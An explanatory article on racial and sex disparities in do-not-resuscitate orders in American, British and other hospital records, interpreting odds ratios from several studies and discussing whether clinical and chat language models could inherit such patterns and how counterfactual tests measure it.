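# Racial and gender disparities in do-not-resuscitate orders and other clinical decisions, and whether language models inherit them

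## What a do-not-resuscitate order is and what it would mean for a model to inherit a disparity

A do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order is a medical order not to attempt resuscitation if a patient's heart or breathing stops. Some hospitals and guidelines call it a DNAR (do not attempt resuscitation) or DNACPR (do not attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation) order. Studies of hospital records, most of them from the United States, have found that clinicians write these orders at different rates for different groups, for instance less often for Black patients than for White patients. Researchers have trained language models on clinical notes, which contain these orders, and have also asked general-purpose models for advice about seriously ill patients. Whether the models inherit the differences between groups depends partly on what "inherit" means.

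### What the order covers

Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) can involve chest compressions, electric shocks, artificial ventilation and injected drugs. According to the British NHS patient guide *Do not attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (DNACPR) decisions*, CPR restarts the heart or breathing in one or two of every ten people, and only a few recover fully. Compressions can break ribs and puncture lungs, and survivors may have permanent heart or brain damage.

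If a patient has no do-not-resuscitate order, staff normally start CPR at once. The American Heart Association's *Part 3* (2025), the ethics chapter of its resuscitation guidelines, makes exceptions in hospital for patients who are known not to want CPR and those who show signs of irreversible death. Hospital staff call a cardiac arrest a "code", and the "code status" in a patient's record shows whether staff should attempt resuscitation. "Full code" means they should. The EMSC Improvement Center's material on emergency care lists other entries, including "do not intubate" and "comfort measures only".

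A DNR order rules out only resuscitation. The patient can still have antibiotics, dialysis or an operation, and the American Medical Association (AMA) tells physicians in its code of ethics to make this clear to the patient, the family and the care team. The code allows an order for any patient at risk of cardiac arrest, regardless of age or whether the illness is terminal.

Some clinicians wrongly treat a DNR order as a limit on care other than resuscitation. *A content and quality analysis on open online platform videos* cites recent studies in which 30–70% of health professionals made this mistake. *Further deliberating the relationship between do-not-resuscitate and the increased risk of death* describes a questionnaire of 241 physicians, who were less inclined to offer aggressive life-extending treatment to a patient with an order. It also describes a study of brain hemorrhage in which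 patients with orders received less of the recommended care. Comparisons of real patients are hard to interpret, because those with orders are often sicker and may want less treatment. An order also doesn't always affect other care. Among the intensive-care patients in *The Impact of Signing Do-Not-Resuscitate Orders*, a signed order led staff to withhold resuscitation but did little to prompt them to withdraw treatment that no longer helped.

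### Who decides, and when

In the United States, the decision about a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order normally belongs to the patient. If the patient can no longer make decisions, it passes to a surrogate, usually a relative or someone the patient has appointed, who should choose what the patient would have chosen. When nobody knows the patient's wishes and there is no surrogate, the American Medical Association (AMA) tells the physician to consult an ethics committee or a similar body before entering an order. Physicians may withhold CPR on their own authority only under certain conditions, which the AMA's *DNR orders in a public health crisis* discusses. The American Heart Association describes a middle course, "informed nondissent," in which the clinician tells the family that staff will not attempt CPR unless the family objects.

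British doctors have more power over DNR orders than American doctors do. They can issue one over the patient's objection, and no one can demand CPR. Patients have a right to be told and to take part in the discussion, unless telling them would cause harm. A British DNR rate therefore reflects doctors' judgment more directly than an American rate, which in principle reflects what patients and families chose.

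Ideally, patients make this choice through advance care planning, the conversations and documents in which they state what treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. The AMA wants physicians to discuss resuscitation early, while the patient can still decide, and again as the illness changes. Many orders come much later. *Race and Ethnicity and Early Do Not Attempt Resuscitation Orders* (Raymond-King, Wan and colleagues, 2026) followed 93,843 patients at more than 350 American hospitals whom staff had revived after their hearts stopped in hospital. About 24% had a DNR order within 12 hours and 36% within 72 hours, although guidelines advise waiting at least 72 hours before judging how well the brain will recover. Many of these patients were probably too ill to take part in the decision.

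### Withdrawing treatment and choosing hospice

Life-sustaining treatment, such as mechanical ventilation or dialysis, keeps a patient alive when organs fail. The AMA (2013) describes it as prolonging life "without reversing the underlying medical condition". Clinicians can withhold it by never starting it, or withdraw it by stopping it. The AMA sees no ethical difference between the two. Neither means an end to care, according to AMA guidance, since pain relief and other suitable treatment continue.

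A DNR order applies only to cardiopulmonary resuscitation, so a patient on a ventilator can have one and stay on the ventilator. *Resuscitation policy should focus on the patient, not the decision* (Fritz, Slowther and Perkins, 2017) points out that a DNR order is unusual among medical decisions because it anticipates a future event and concerns a treatment that staff will not give.

Hospice is a program of comfort care for people who are dying. Under Medicare, the federal insurance program that covers most older Americans, a patient enters hospice by signing a statement after physicians have certified a prognosis of six months or less, according to CMS's *Hospice*. Entering hospice does not require a DNR order. In the Health Care Financing Administration's *Advance Directives and Do Not Resuscitate (DNR) in Medicare Hospice* (2000), officials told hospices that they could not refuse to revive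 a patient who wanted resuscitation. The officials counted DNR orders as advance directives, and hospitals and hospices still may not make care conditional on an advance directive under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 489.102 Requirements for providers*. Studies of hospice use or ventilator withdrawal are therefore not studies of DNR orders, even when they include the same patients.

### Why neither a high nor a low rate is good in itself

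A DNR order spares a dying patient who does not want CPR a violent and probably useless procedure. But if staff read the order too broadly, it can cut off useful care for a patient with a survivable illness. Nearly half of hospital patients with DNR orders survive to discharge, according to the National Center for Ethics' *DNR Orders and Medical Futility* (2000), which was written for American veterans' hospitals.

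A missing order is just as ambiguous. The patient may have thought about it and want every available treatment. It may also be that nobody raised the subject, or that someone raised it badly, without an interpreter or an honest account of the prognosis. The American Heart Association notes that marginalized patients may receive less detailed prognoses and have less access to interpreters. In a hospital database, all these patients have the same empty field for the order. Raymond-King and colleagues acknowledge that their registry doesn't show how families and clinicians reached their decisions. A lower rate of orders in one group could mean that its members more often get the treatment they want, that clinicians talk to them less, or both.

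### Disparities and odds ratios

The disparity that hospital studies can usually measure is a difference in care between groups that remains after accounting for medical need. Such a difference may or may not be unfair. The Institute of Medicine's 2002 report *Unequal Treatment*, which *Incorporating translational research with clinical research to increase effectiveness in healthcare* summarizes, used a stricter definition that also excluded differences due to patients' preferences. Researchers can rarely apply that definition because hospital databases seldom record preferences. The National Academies' *Ending Unequal Treatment* (2024) ties the term "health disparity" to social disadvantage, but its committee preferred to describe its own findings as "inequities", a word that implies unfairness.

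Most studies report a disparity as an odds ratio. The odds of an order are the number of patients who have one divided by the number who do not, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. A ratio of 1 means no difference. An adjusted odds ratio makes statistical allowance for other measured differences between the groups, such as age or diagnosis. Here is an invented hospital with 120 patients in each of two groups:

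| Patients | Group A with a DNR order | Group B with a DNR order | Odds ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 45 of 90 | 10 of 30 | 0.50 |
| Younger | 6 of 30 | 10 of 90 | 0.50 |
| All | 51 of 120 | 20 of 120 | 0.27 |

Among the older patients, the odds of having an order are 45 to 45 in group A, or 1, and 10 to 20 in group B, or 0.5. The odds ratio for patients of all ages is 0.27, partly because group A is older and older patients in both groups are more likely to have an order. The ratio adjusted for age is 0.50, which means that patients in group B have half the odds of having an order. Their likelihood of having one is more than half that of group A. Among older patients, 33% of group B and 50% of group A have an order, so those in group B are two-thirds as likely to have one.

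Adjustment can also change the direction of a result. Raymond-King and colleagues compared Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients with White patients and found an odds ratio for an order within 12 hours of 0.91 before adjustment and 1.15 after it. The Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander group was small, and the adjusted ratio's 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.80 to 1.65. The study therefore could not establish whether these patients were more likely, less likely or equally likely to have an early order.

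The size of a disparity depends on what researchers adjust for, as *Health Disparities and Cancer* points out for income and education. *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities* gives the example of a study of emergency surgery in which adjusting for the hospital substantially reduced the estimated gap between Black and White patients. That adjustment suits a question about unequal treatment within a hospital, but it hides the gap if the cause is that Black patients more often end up in worse hospitals.

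### How a language model learns from text

A language model learns by predicting words. In one common method, developers hide a word in a sentence, such as "Met with daughter, patient is now ___", and the model assigns a probability to every word that could fill the blank. The training program then slightly changes the model's internal numbers to make the real word more probable, and repeats this over millions of sentences. In the other common method, the model predicts the next word from the words before it, which is also how it later writes text.

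This procedure does not separate medical knowledge from the habits of the people who wrote the text. If notes about one group mention DNR orders more often, the model can learn that pattern just as it learns that "chest" often comes before "pain". It may not learn the pattern if the notes rarely mention the group or if other words, such as the patient's age, predict the order better.

A clinical language model is trained, or trained further, on the notes that clinicians write about patients. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) did this with intensive care notes in *Hurtful Words*. A chat model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, is a general-purpose model that answers questions in conversation. It learns mostly from web pages, books, articles and code, and is then trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people judge helpful and harmless. It may never have processed a hospital's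 private notes, but it could still learn a pattern in DNR orders from published medical writing, including the studies that report the pattern.

### Three meanings of "inherit"

A model may associate DNR orders with one group of patients more than another. For example, if a sentence about a DNR order leaves the patient's gender blank, the model may assign a higher probability to "man" than to "woman". This difference in word probabilities need not affect any decision.

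A model may also predict which patients have a DNR order in their records. The more accurately it predicts what clinicians did, the more closely it reproduces their pattern, including orders that went against a patient's wishes and orders missing because no one asked. This becomes dangerous when a hospital uses the predictions as advice about whom to approach about an order, because the resulting decisions enter the records used to train the next model. The American Heart Association warns of a similar loop in medical prognosis, where past decisions to stop treatment make poor outcomes look inevitable.

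Finally, a model may recommend different care for patients who are identical except for race or gender. This comes closest to what people usually mean by discrimination.

A model can do one of these without the others. Suppose a hospital deletes every mention of race from its notes and trains a model on them to predict DNR orders. Orders at this hospital usually follow a family meeting, and staff hold fewer meetings with the families of Black patients. The model will predict fewer orders for Black patients because their notes mention fewer meetings. But it has learned no link between words for race and DNR orders, and it makes the same prediction for any two patients with the same notes. A chat model could instead complete sentences about one group with "DNR" more readily while advising every clinician to ask the patient.

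Researchers look for unequal recommendations with a counterfactual test. They write a case, say a 78-year-old with advanced heart failure and pneumonia, and make copies that differ only in the patient's race, gender or name. They ask the model the same question about each copy, such as whether to recommend a DNR order, and compare the answers. Chat models often give different answers to the same prompt, so researchers need many cases or repeated runs to tell whether a difference comes from the changed words or from chance.

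The test detects only different recommendations for otherwise identical patients. It misses any association that doesn't affect the recommendation. It also misses the pattern in the invented hospital. That hospital's model would pass because every copy of a case mentions the same family meetings, whereas not all of the hospital's own patients had them.

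## Hospital records on race and do-not-resuscitate orders

Researchers have compared do-not-resuscitate (DNR) orders for Black and White patients in American hospital records since at least the 1990s. Raymond-King and colleagues cite *Racial variation in the use of do-not-resuscitate orders* (Shepardson, Gordon and colleagues, 1999) among earlier studies that found fewer orders for Black patients, and most later studies have found the same. *Factors Associated with Do Not Resuscitate Status and Palliative Care* (Rachoin, Debski and colleagues, 2024) reports that in earlier work, Black patients had DNR orders about half as often as White patients. The size of the gap depends heavily on which patients the researchers count and whether they compare patients in the same hospital.

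### Patients revived after a cardiac arrest

The registry study by Raymond-King and colleagues of patients revived after a cardiac arrest in hospital has some of the most recent figures, from 2018 to 2023. The researchers excluded anyone who had a DNR order before the arrest and counted the orders entered within 12 hours and within 72 hours. The odds ratios below compare each group with White patients, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

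| Patients | Order within 12 hours | Order within 72 hours | Adjusted odds ratio, 12 hours | Adjusted odds ratio, 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White (56,989) | 25.3% | 37.4% | 1 | 1 |
| Black (21,261) | 21.4% | 32.7% | 0.74 (0.69–0.79) | 0.73 (0.69–0.77) |
| Hispanic (6,998) | 22.2% | 33.2% | 0.90 (0.82–0.99) | 0.89 (0.83–0.97) |
| American Indian or Alaska Native (2,380) | 21.3% | 33.4% | 0.78 (0.67–0.91) | 0.86 (0.76–0.98) |

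Among White patients, 25.3% had a do-not-resuscitate order within 12 hours and 74.7% did not, so the odds were 25.3/74.7, or 0.339. Among Black patients, the odds were 21.4/78.6, or 0.272. The unadjusted odds ratio for Black patients was therefore 0.272/0.339, or 0.80. Black patients had about four fewer early orders per 100 patients than White patients.

The researchers then adjusted for many characteristics, including age, other illnesses, the heart's rhythm during the arrest and the length of the resuscitation. The ratio for Black patients fell from 0.80 to 0.74, so the gap widened. Adjusting for age alone would have narrowed the gap, because older patients get more orders and 18% of the White patients were 80 or older, compared with 12% of the Black patients. But the Black patients were sicker. About 51% had kidney problems, compared with 34% of White patients, and 87% scored above 9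 on a scale used to predict poor outcomes after resuscitation, compared with 80%. Doctors and families would normally choose early orders more often for such patients, which probably explains why the gap widened after adjustment.

One of the adjustments, for the time from resuscitation to a DNR order, discharge or death, is questionable. For a patient with an early order, that time is how long it took to enter the order, so the model uses part of the outcome to predict the outcome. This makes the adjusted ratios less reliable than the raw percentages, although both show a difference in the same direction.

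Excluding patients with earlier orders may also have made the gap look smaller than it is among hospital patients generally. If White patients more often had an order before the arrest, the comparison left out more of the White patients who did not want CPR. Missing data on race are a smaller problem. Hospitals recorded no race or ethnicity for 5,004 patients, about 5% of the total, and these patients also had early orders less often than White patients.

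### Survival among patients with early orders

Raymond-King and colleagues also examined whether early orders help explain why fewer Black patients leave hospital alive after a cardiac arrest. Overall, 39.0% of White patients survived to discharge, compared with 33.7% of Black patients, 34.5% of Hispanic patients and 34.2% of American Indian or Alaska Native patients. Among patients with an order within 72 hours, the adjusted odds of survival were almost the same for Black and White patients (odds ratio 0.98, confidence interval 0.86 to 1.10). The researchers concluded that early orders alone are unlikely to cause the gap in survival.

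The patient counts printed beside these ratios are for the wrong group. They include 22,226 White survivors and 34,751 White deaths, nearly all the White patients in the study, but only 21,324 White patients had an order within 72 hours. The counts also give an unadjusted odds ratio of 0.80 for Black patients, while the published one is 0.87. The ratios probably describe patients with early orders, as specified in the paper's methods section, but readers cannot check them or work out how many of those patients survived.

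The lack of a significant difference for the smaller groups does not rule out considerably worse survival. The adjusted ratio was 0.82 for Hispanic patients, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.00, and 0.77 for American Indian or Alaska Native patients, with an interval from 0.56 to 1.06. For Black patients, there is reason to doubt that early orders cause the survival gap. They had fewer early orders but still died more often, even though an early order is more likely to lower a patient's chance of survival than to raise it.

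### Hospital patients in general

Rachoin and colleagues looked beyond patients who had just had a cardiac arrest, a small and very sick group, and used the National Inpatient Sample, a federal database of American hospital stays. They analyzed 23.4 million records from 2016 to 2019 and identified DNR orders by a billing code. By their counts, 4.0% of Black patients' records and 8.4% of White patients' records had an order, an unadjusted odds ratio of about 0.45.

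After adjustment for age, sex, insurance, year, chronic illnesses and certain diagnoses, the ratio was 0.72. This adjustment narrowed the gap, whereas adjustment widened it among patients revived after cardiac arrest. Age is a likely reason for the narrowing. The average age was 79 for patients with a DNR order but no palliative care (care that aims to relieve symptoms) and 57 for patients with neither. If White patients in the database were older than Black patients, as they were in the cardiac arrest study, age would account for much of the raw difference.

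The confidence interval for the adjusted ratio was 0.71 to 0.72. It is this narrow because there were so many records, but the comparison could still be biased. The model included a score for chronic illness but no measure of how ill patients were when they arrived, such as blood pressure or oxygen level. Two patients with pneumonia can look alike in billing data even if one walks into the hospital and the other arrives unconscious.

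The paper is also unclear about who is in the sample. It says the patients all had at least one of a dozen serious conditions, such as heart failure, sepsis or lung cancer. Yet its counts for these conditions add up to less than 10 million, so more than half of the 23.4 million records must lack all of them. The sample looks more like adult hospital patients in general. The adjusted ratio may still be about right for that wider population, but it shouldn't be read as a result about people close to death.

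The gap seems to have grown. The share of all patients with a DNR order rose from 6.3% in 2016 to 7.7% in 2019, with increases among White, Hispanic and Asian patients but not among Black patients. Black and White patients received palliative care at similar rates after adjustment, so a lack of contact with palliative care staff may not be the main reason for the gap in DNR orders.

### Differences within and between hospitals

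Rachoin and colleagues did not adjust for the hospital where a patient was treated, and a national gap can arise even if every hospital treats its Black and White patients alike. Suppose one hospital writes DNR orders for 20% of its patients of either race, and another writes them for 10%. If 80 of every 100 White patients go to the first hospital and 80 of every 100 Black patients go to the second, 18% of White patients and 12% of Black patients will have an order, because care differs between the two hospitals.

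Large differences between hospitals do exist. In *Do Not Attempt Resuscitation Order Rates in Hospitalized Patients With Heart Failure*, Shore, O'Leary and colleagues (2022) studied 472 California hospitals from 2010 to 2016. They counted orders from the first 24 hours of stays for heart failure, heart attack, pneumonia and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung disease. They ranked the hospitals by the share of patients who were Black and divided them into five groups.

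Black people made up at most 2% of patients in the group with the fewest Black patients, and between 14% and 70% in the group with the most. The adjusted odds of a do-not-resuscitate order for a heart failure patient were 3.18 times as high in the first group as in the second, and the ratio declined steadily across the groups in between. The figures for COPD were almost identical, and for pneumonia the ratio was 2.70. The article's abstract and ACP Hospitalist's *Do-not-attempt-resuscitation order rates compared for heart failure, other hospital conditions* (2022) mention this pattern only for heart failure and COPD. The full results also show it for pneumonia, with signs of a weaker pattern for heart attacks, where the ratio was 1.66 (interval 1.12 to 2.45).

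These ratios do not compare Black patients with White patients. Shore and colleagues left each patient's own race out of their model because it overlapped too much with the hospital's share of Black patients. The model therefore can't show whether White patients in hospitals with many Black patients also had fewer orders, or whether the low rates there came mostly from the Black patients. In the raw data, White patients had more orders for all four conditions.

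The study also used the median odds ratio to measure how much DNR orders varied between hospitals. This is the median, over pairs of similar patients at two randomly chosen hospitals, of the higher odds of having an order divided by the lower. It was 2.80 for heart failure and 2.18 for heart attacks. By comparison, an odds ratio of 0.74 for Black patients means that White patients' odds are about 1.35 times as high. Where patients are treated therefore seems to affect their chance of having an order more than their race does, though some of the variation may come from how carefully hospitals enter the codes. In an earlier check of the California data, the DNR code agreed with the patient's chart 84% of the time.

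The gap also exists within hospitals. The model in Raymond-King and colleagues gave every hospital its own baseline rate of orders, so the ratio of 0.74 mainly compares patients at the same hospital. Barnato, Johnson and colleagues (2022) took a similar approach in *Advance Care Planning and Treatment Intensity Before Death*, with 7,997 COVID-19 patients at 135 American community hospitals in the spring of 2020. After adjustment, 13% of White patients and 7% of Black patients had a DNR order. The hospital doctors at these sites came from a single medical group that had promoted advance care planning since 2017. The difference in billed planning conversations was much smaller, with adjusted rates of 12% for White patients and 11% for Black patients. The researchers had no data on vital signs or organ failure, so they could not fully account for how ill the patients were.

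In *Disparities in end-of-life care for minoritized racial and ethnic patients*, Cid, Quan Vega and colleagues (2024) examined both kinds of difference among patients who died in New York hospitals between 2016 and 2018. Across 143,713 deaths at 188 hospitals, the adjusted odds ratio for Black patients was 0.91, much closer to 1 than in the national data. In hospitals that served many Black patients, it was 0.80. The gap therefore also existed where Black patients were common, and it may have been largest there. It was about the same whether or not a hospital had specialist palliative care.

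Comparing only patients who died in hospital removes some of the differences in prognosis, since all of them turned out to be near death. But it leaves out patients who go home or to a hospice to die, many of whom have DNR orders. If White patients leave in this way more often, the comparison will understate the racial difference in DNR orders.

Evidence about individual doctors is more limited. *End-of-Life Care for Older Adults With Dementia by Race and Ethnicity* used Medicare data to study how intensively patients with dementia were treated before they died. Black and Hispanic patients received more intensive treatment than White patients, and the differences barely narrowed when the researchers compared patients of the same physician. This is evidence that racial differences in end-of-life treatment don't arise only because patients see different doctors, though the result does not concern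 DNR orders.

Some studies have found no clear racial difference after adjustment for other factors. *Code status orders in hospitalized patients with COVID-19* found that White patients at two Midwestern institutions more often had orders against resuscitation or intubation, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. *Reversals and limitations on high-intensity, life-sustaining treatments* followed patients who began critical care such as mechanical ventilation. At the start, 4% had a DNR order, and 16% of those who began as full code got one later. These later orders did not differ significantly between racial groups after adjustment.

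A result that is not statistically significant can be compatible with a real gap, especially in a smaller study. The second study also adjusted for the type of treatment and the specialty of the medical team, which can hide part of the disparity if patients of different races get different treatments or see different teams. The gap may also shrink once a patient is on life support and staff have to discuss the next step with the family. The high share of patients who had a DNR order by the time they died in hospital (82%) fits this explanation.

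### Conflicting results for Hispanic patients

Results vary more across studies for Hispanic patients than for Black patients. Some studies found that Hispanic patients had fewer do-not-resuscitate orders than other patients, while the New York study found that they had slightly more.

| Study | Patients | Orders counted | Odds ratio for Hispanic patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shore and colleagues | Four conditions, California | First 24 hours of the stay | 0.67 to 0.81, depending on the condition |
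| Raymond-King and colleagues | Revived after cardiac arrest | First 12 hours after revival | 0.90 |
| Barnato and colleagues | All COVID-19 patients | At any time in the stay | 0.6 |
| Barnato and colleagues | COVID-19 patients who died | At any time in the stay | 0.9 |
| Cid and colleagues | Died in a New York hospital | At any time in the final stay | 1.07 |

Timing may explain much of the conflict. The studies with the lowest ratios either counted early orders or included many patients who recovered. In the two comparisons limited to patients who died, the ratio was close to 1. We would expect this pattern if Hispanic patients often get an order late, after intensive treatment has failed.

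The COVID-19 data offer some support for this explanation. Barnato and colleagues grouped the patients who died by whether they had been on a ventilator and whether they had a DNR order. After adjustment, 43% of Hispanic patients who died had both, compared with 26% of White patients. White patients were more likely to have an order and no ventilation (39%, compared with 17% of Hispanic patients). Black patients were more likely than White patients to have ventilation and no order (36%, compared with 21%). The researchers inferred that Hispanic patients more often received a trial of life support before treatment was limited, but called their conclusions about these patterns speculative.

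The sample included only 77 Hispanic patients who died, so their ratio of 0.9 has a wide confidence interval, from 0.5 to 1.8. Timing may not be the whole explanation. The California study compared Hispanic patients with everyone else, while the other studies compared them with White patients. "Hispanic" also covers people with very different backgrounds, and the Hispanic populations of New York and California differ.

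### How DNR orders affect comparisons of death rates

Differences in DNR orders can also distort research on whether hospitals give patients of different races equally good care. Researchers often judge this by comparing death rates, adjusted for age and illness. In *Adjustment for do-not-resuscitate orders reverses the apparent in-hospital mortality advantage* (2005), Bardach, Zhao and colleagues tested how much DNR orders affect these comparisons, using records of 327,890 patients admitted to California hospitals in 1999 with conditions such as stroke, heart failure and pneumonia.

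About 7.7% of the patients had a DNR order within 24 hours of admission. After adjustment, the odds of an order were 1.75 times as high for non-Hispanic White patients as for all other patients. Patients with an order had seven times the odds of dying in hospital. White patients seemed to have a higher risk of death when the researchers left DNR orders out of the model (odds ratio 1.09), but a lower risk when they included them (odds ratio 0.94).

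The reversal happens because a DNR order adds information missing from the other data. Patients with orders are often sicker than their age and diagnosis suggest, and some have chosen comfort over a longer life. White patients had more orders, so the first model compared a group with more dying patients with a group that had fewer. That made care for White patients look worse than it was and could have hidden worse care for other patients.

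Adding DNR orders to the model can still give the wrong answer. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients are equally ill and get equally good care. In each group, 100 patients are gravely ill and half of them die, 200 are moderately ill and a fifth of them die, and 700 are mildly ill and 1% of them die. Doctors write DNR orders for all gravely and moderately ill patients in group A, but only for the gravely ill in group B.

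| Invented patients | Deaths in group A | Deaths in group B |
|---|---|---|
| With a DNR order | 90 of 300 (30%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Without a DNR order | 7 of 700 (1%) | 47 of 900 (5%) |
| All | 97 of 1,000 | 97 of 1,000 |

Group A appears to do better both among patients with orders and among those without, even though the same number of people died in each group. This happens because moderately ill patients have orders in group A but not in group B. If California doctors wrote orders for White patients at an earlier stage of illness, this could explain part of the change from 1.09 to 0.94. An order can also contribute to a death by ruling out CPR or leading staff to withhold other treatment. In that case, adjusting for orders removes some of the effect researchers are trying to measure.

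The same problem affects hospital ratings in the United States. Pollock, Herrin and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Do-Not-Resuscitate Patient Case Mix*, analyzed 4.9 million hospital stays and found that hospitals where a larger share of patients arrived with a DNR order had higher reported 30-day death rates. These rates help determine financial penalties and quality ratings. Since California hospitals with many Black patients had fewer early DNR orders, a rating system that doesn't account for the orders could make some of those hospitals look better than they are.

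### Evidence from outside the United States

There is little evidence from outside the United States, and much of it comes from Britain during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Do not attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (DNACPR) decisions in people admitted* (Sutton, Goodacre and colleagues, 2021) covers 12,748 adults admitted to British hospitals with suspected COVID-19 between March and May 2020. Of these patients, 31% had a DNR order on or before the day they arrived. Among those whose ethnicity was known, 34% of White patients, 21% of Black patients and 15% of Asian patients had such an order.

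The adjusted odds ratio, relative to White patients, was 0.57 for Asian patients and 0.73 for Black patients. The second figure is almost the same as the American ones, but only 75 Black patients in the study had an early order. The confidence interval for Black patients ran from 0.52 to 1.02, so chance could explain their difference from White patients.

This study had better information about illness than most of the American ones, including patients' breathing rate, oxygen level and alertness on arrival, and how well they could look after themselves. Patients confined to a bed or chair had more than five times the odds of an early order that fully active patients had. But ethnicity was missing for 18% of patients, and the model did not adjust for differences between hospitals. Because British doctors have more authority over these orders, patients' own choices may explain less of the gap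 than in the United States, though they could still explain some of it.

Bows and Herring (2022), in *DNACPR decisions during Covid-19*, found what looks like the opposite pattern. They sent freedom of information requests to 313 English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, and got usable data from 23. Black Caribbean people accounted for 2.19% of DNR orders but 1.1% of the national population. But Bows and Herring point out that the trusts that replied may have served areas with more Black Caribbean residents. Their data also lacked the total number of Black Caribbean patients in these hospitals, so they don't show what share of those patients had an order. The ethnic mix of patients with orders did not change noticeably during the pandemic.

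Five of the trusts told Bows and Herring whether staff had consulted the patient, which hospital databases rarely record. Staff had not done so in 20% of 14,167 cases. Some of these patients may have been unconscious or unable to decide, and staff may have spoken to relatives instead. The published figures do not break these cases down by ethnicity.

Canadian researchers have studied treatment more than DNR orders. According to *Evaluating satisfaction with the quality and provision of end-of-life care for patients*, earlier work in Ontario found that recent immigrants and ethnic minority patients were more likely to die in intensive care and to receive aggressive treatment in their last six months of life. These findings resemble the American pattern but don't show whether these patients had fewer DNR orders.

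### What the records leave out

Hospital records can show that Black patients have fewer DNR orders than White patients of similar age and with similar diagnoses, but they seldom include what the patient wanted. To find out whether the gap is unfair, researchers would need to compare patients who had expressed the same wishes, such as Black and White patients who had all said they did not want CPR. If fewer of the Black patients in that group had an order, hospitals would be failing to act on their wishes. If the gap disappeared, differences in what patients want would be a more likely explanation, although those wishes might depend on what doctors had told them.

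The databases also keep only a single entry for a decision that may change. Sutton and colleagues recorded only the first decision for each patient and did not know whether anyone later reversed it. The California data cover only the first 24 hours of a stay, so a patient who agreed to an order on the second day counts as having none. If one group tends to decide later, as Hispanic patients may, its rate will look too low.

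*Factors Associated with Do-Not-Resuscitate Orders*, an American study that included patients' preferences, linked the timing of orders to those preferences and to the chance of surviving two months. Doctors also wrote orders sooner for patients over 75, whatever their prognosis. After adjustment for these factors, the use and timing of orders still varied substantially between hospitals and between medical specialties.

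## Hospital records on sex and do-not-resuscitate orders

Studies that compare the sexes mostly find either more DNR orders among women than among men or no clear difference. The widest gaps appear after a stroke. Among American hospital patients in general, the gap is small, and smaller than the gap between Black and White patients. The women in these studies are often older than the men, and older patients get more DNR orders, so the results depend a good deal on how each study adjusted for age.

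### Brain hemorrhage

Ganti, Jain and colleagues (2013), in *Female Gender Remains an Independent Risk Factor for Poor Outcome*, reviewed the records of 245 adults who came to an American emergency department between 2006 and 2008 with a first hemorrhage inside the brain. After admission, 62 of the 125 women (49.6%) and 36 of the 120 men (30%) received a new DNR order, an odds ratio of 2.33. Stroke severity and hemorrhage size did not differ significantly between the sexes, and about a quarter of each group arrived in a coma.

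The ratio of 2.33 is unadjusted, and the women's median age was 77, compared with 69 for the men. Ganti and colleagues adjusted for age when they compared deaths, but not when they compared DNR orders. The published confidence interval, 1.37 to 2.97, also seems to contain a misprint, since the patient counts give an upper limit of about 3.9. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

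A Danish study made the adjustment that Ganti and colleagues did not. *Sex-Differences in Oral Anticoagulant-Related Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (Grundtvig, Ovesen and colleagues, 2022) followed 401 patients in the Copenhagen region who had a brain hemorrhage while taking blood thinners. Within 24 hours, 91 of 175 women (52%) and 76 of 226 men (34%) had a DNR order. The odds ratio for women compared with men was 2.13 before adjustment and 1.91 after it (confidence interval 1.15 to 3.18). For orders within the first week, the adjusted ratio was 1.67 (1.01 to 2.77). Men's orders also came later.

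The adjustments covered age, other illnesses, the size of the hemorrhage and disability before the stroke. The methods section also lists the patient's level of consciousness on arrival, but the notes to the results do not. This matters because the women were slightly less alert when they arrived. The researchers suggest investigating unconscious bias among doctors, but they had no data on what patients wanted, and the same result would appear if more of the women had declined CPR.

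The women also had about half the men's adjusted odds of receiving drugs to reverse the blood thinner. The published results don't show whether the decision about these drugs came before or after the DNR order. More than 90% of both the men and the women with an order in the first day died within a year, so most of these orders went to patients with a very poor outlook, unless the orders themselves hastened many of the deaths.

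*Aggressiveness of care following intracerebral hemorrhage in women and men* also compared patients with brain hemorrhage, but found no gap. The odds ratio for a DNR order or a decision to give only comfort care was 0.96 after adjustment for earlier strokes, dementia and a score that predicts death after a hemorrhage. The interval, 0.77 to 1.22, is consistent with a difference of up to about 30% in the odds. It excludes a gap as large as the Danish estimate of 1.91, but not one near the lower end of the Danish interval. The women in this study were 65 on average, compared with 82 in Denmark, so both results could be right for their own patients.

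### Larger groups of patients

Rachoin and colleagues' study of 23.4 million American hospital records also compared the sexes. After adjustment, women's odds of a DNR order were about 12% higher than men's (odds ratio for men versus women, 0.89). Before adjustment, the rates were almost the same, with orders in 7.2% of men's records and 7.0% of women's by the paper's counts. Many of the women were probably in hospital to give birth, which would lower their raw rate.

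In the same data, men had higher adjusted odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 1.38). If they were sicker in ways billing codes don't capture, we would expect them to have more do-not-resuscitate orders, so the adjusted comparison may understate the gap between equally ill men and women.

Perman, Beaty and colleagues (2020), in *Do Sex Differences Exist in the Establishment of “Do Not Attempt Resuscitation” Orders*, used earlier years of the cardiac arrest registry that Raymond-King and colleagues later analyzed. Their 71,820 patients had all been revived after a cardiac arrest in hospital between 2006 and 2016. By the end of their stay, 45.0% of women and 43.5% of men had a new DNR order. The gap was wider early on, so some of it comes from women getting orders sooner. Within 12 hours, 23.3% of women and 20.2% of men had an order, and within 72 hours, 34.1% of women and 30.8% of men had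 one.

The paper's main result, an adjusted relative risk of 1.15, makes the final gap look larger than it is. The ratio of the final shares, 45.0% and 43.5%, is only 1.03, while the published ratio before adjustment is 1.16. These differ because the statistical model counts orders per hour during which a patient could have received one. A group that gets orders sooner therefore has a higher rate, even if nearly the same share of each group has an order in the end. The adjustments included age, earlier illnesses and details of the arrest, but the registry had no measure of how ill patients were after doctors revived them.

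After adjustment for early do-not-resuscitate orders and other factors, women were as likely as men to leave hospital alive (relative risk 1.00, interval 0.99 to 1.02). Without the adjustment for early orders, the relative risk was 0.98.

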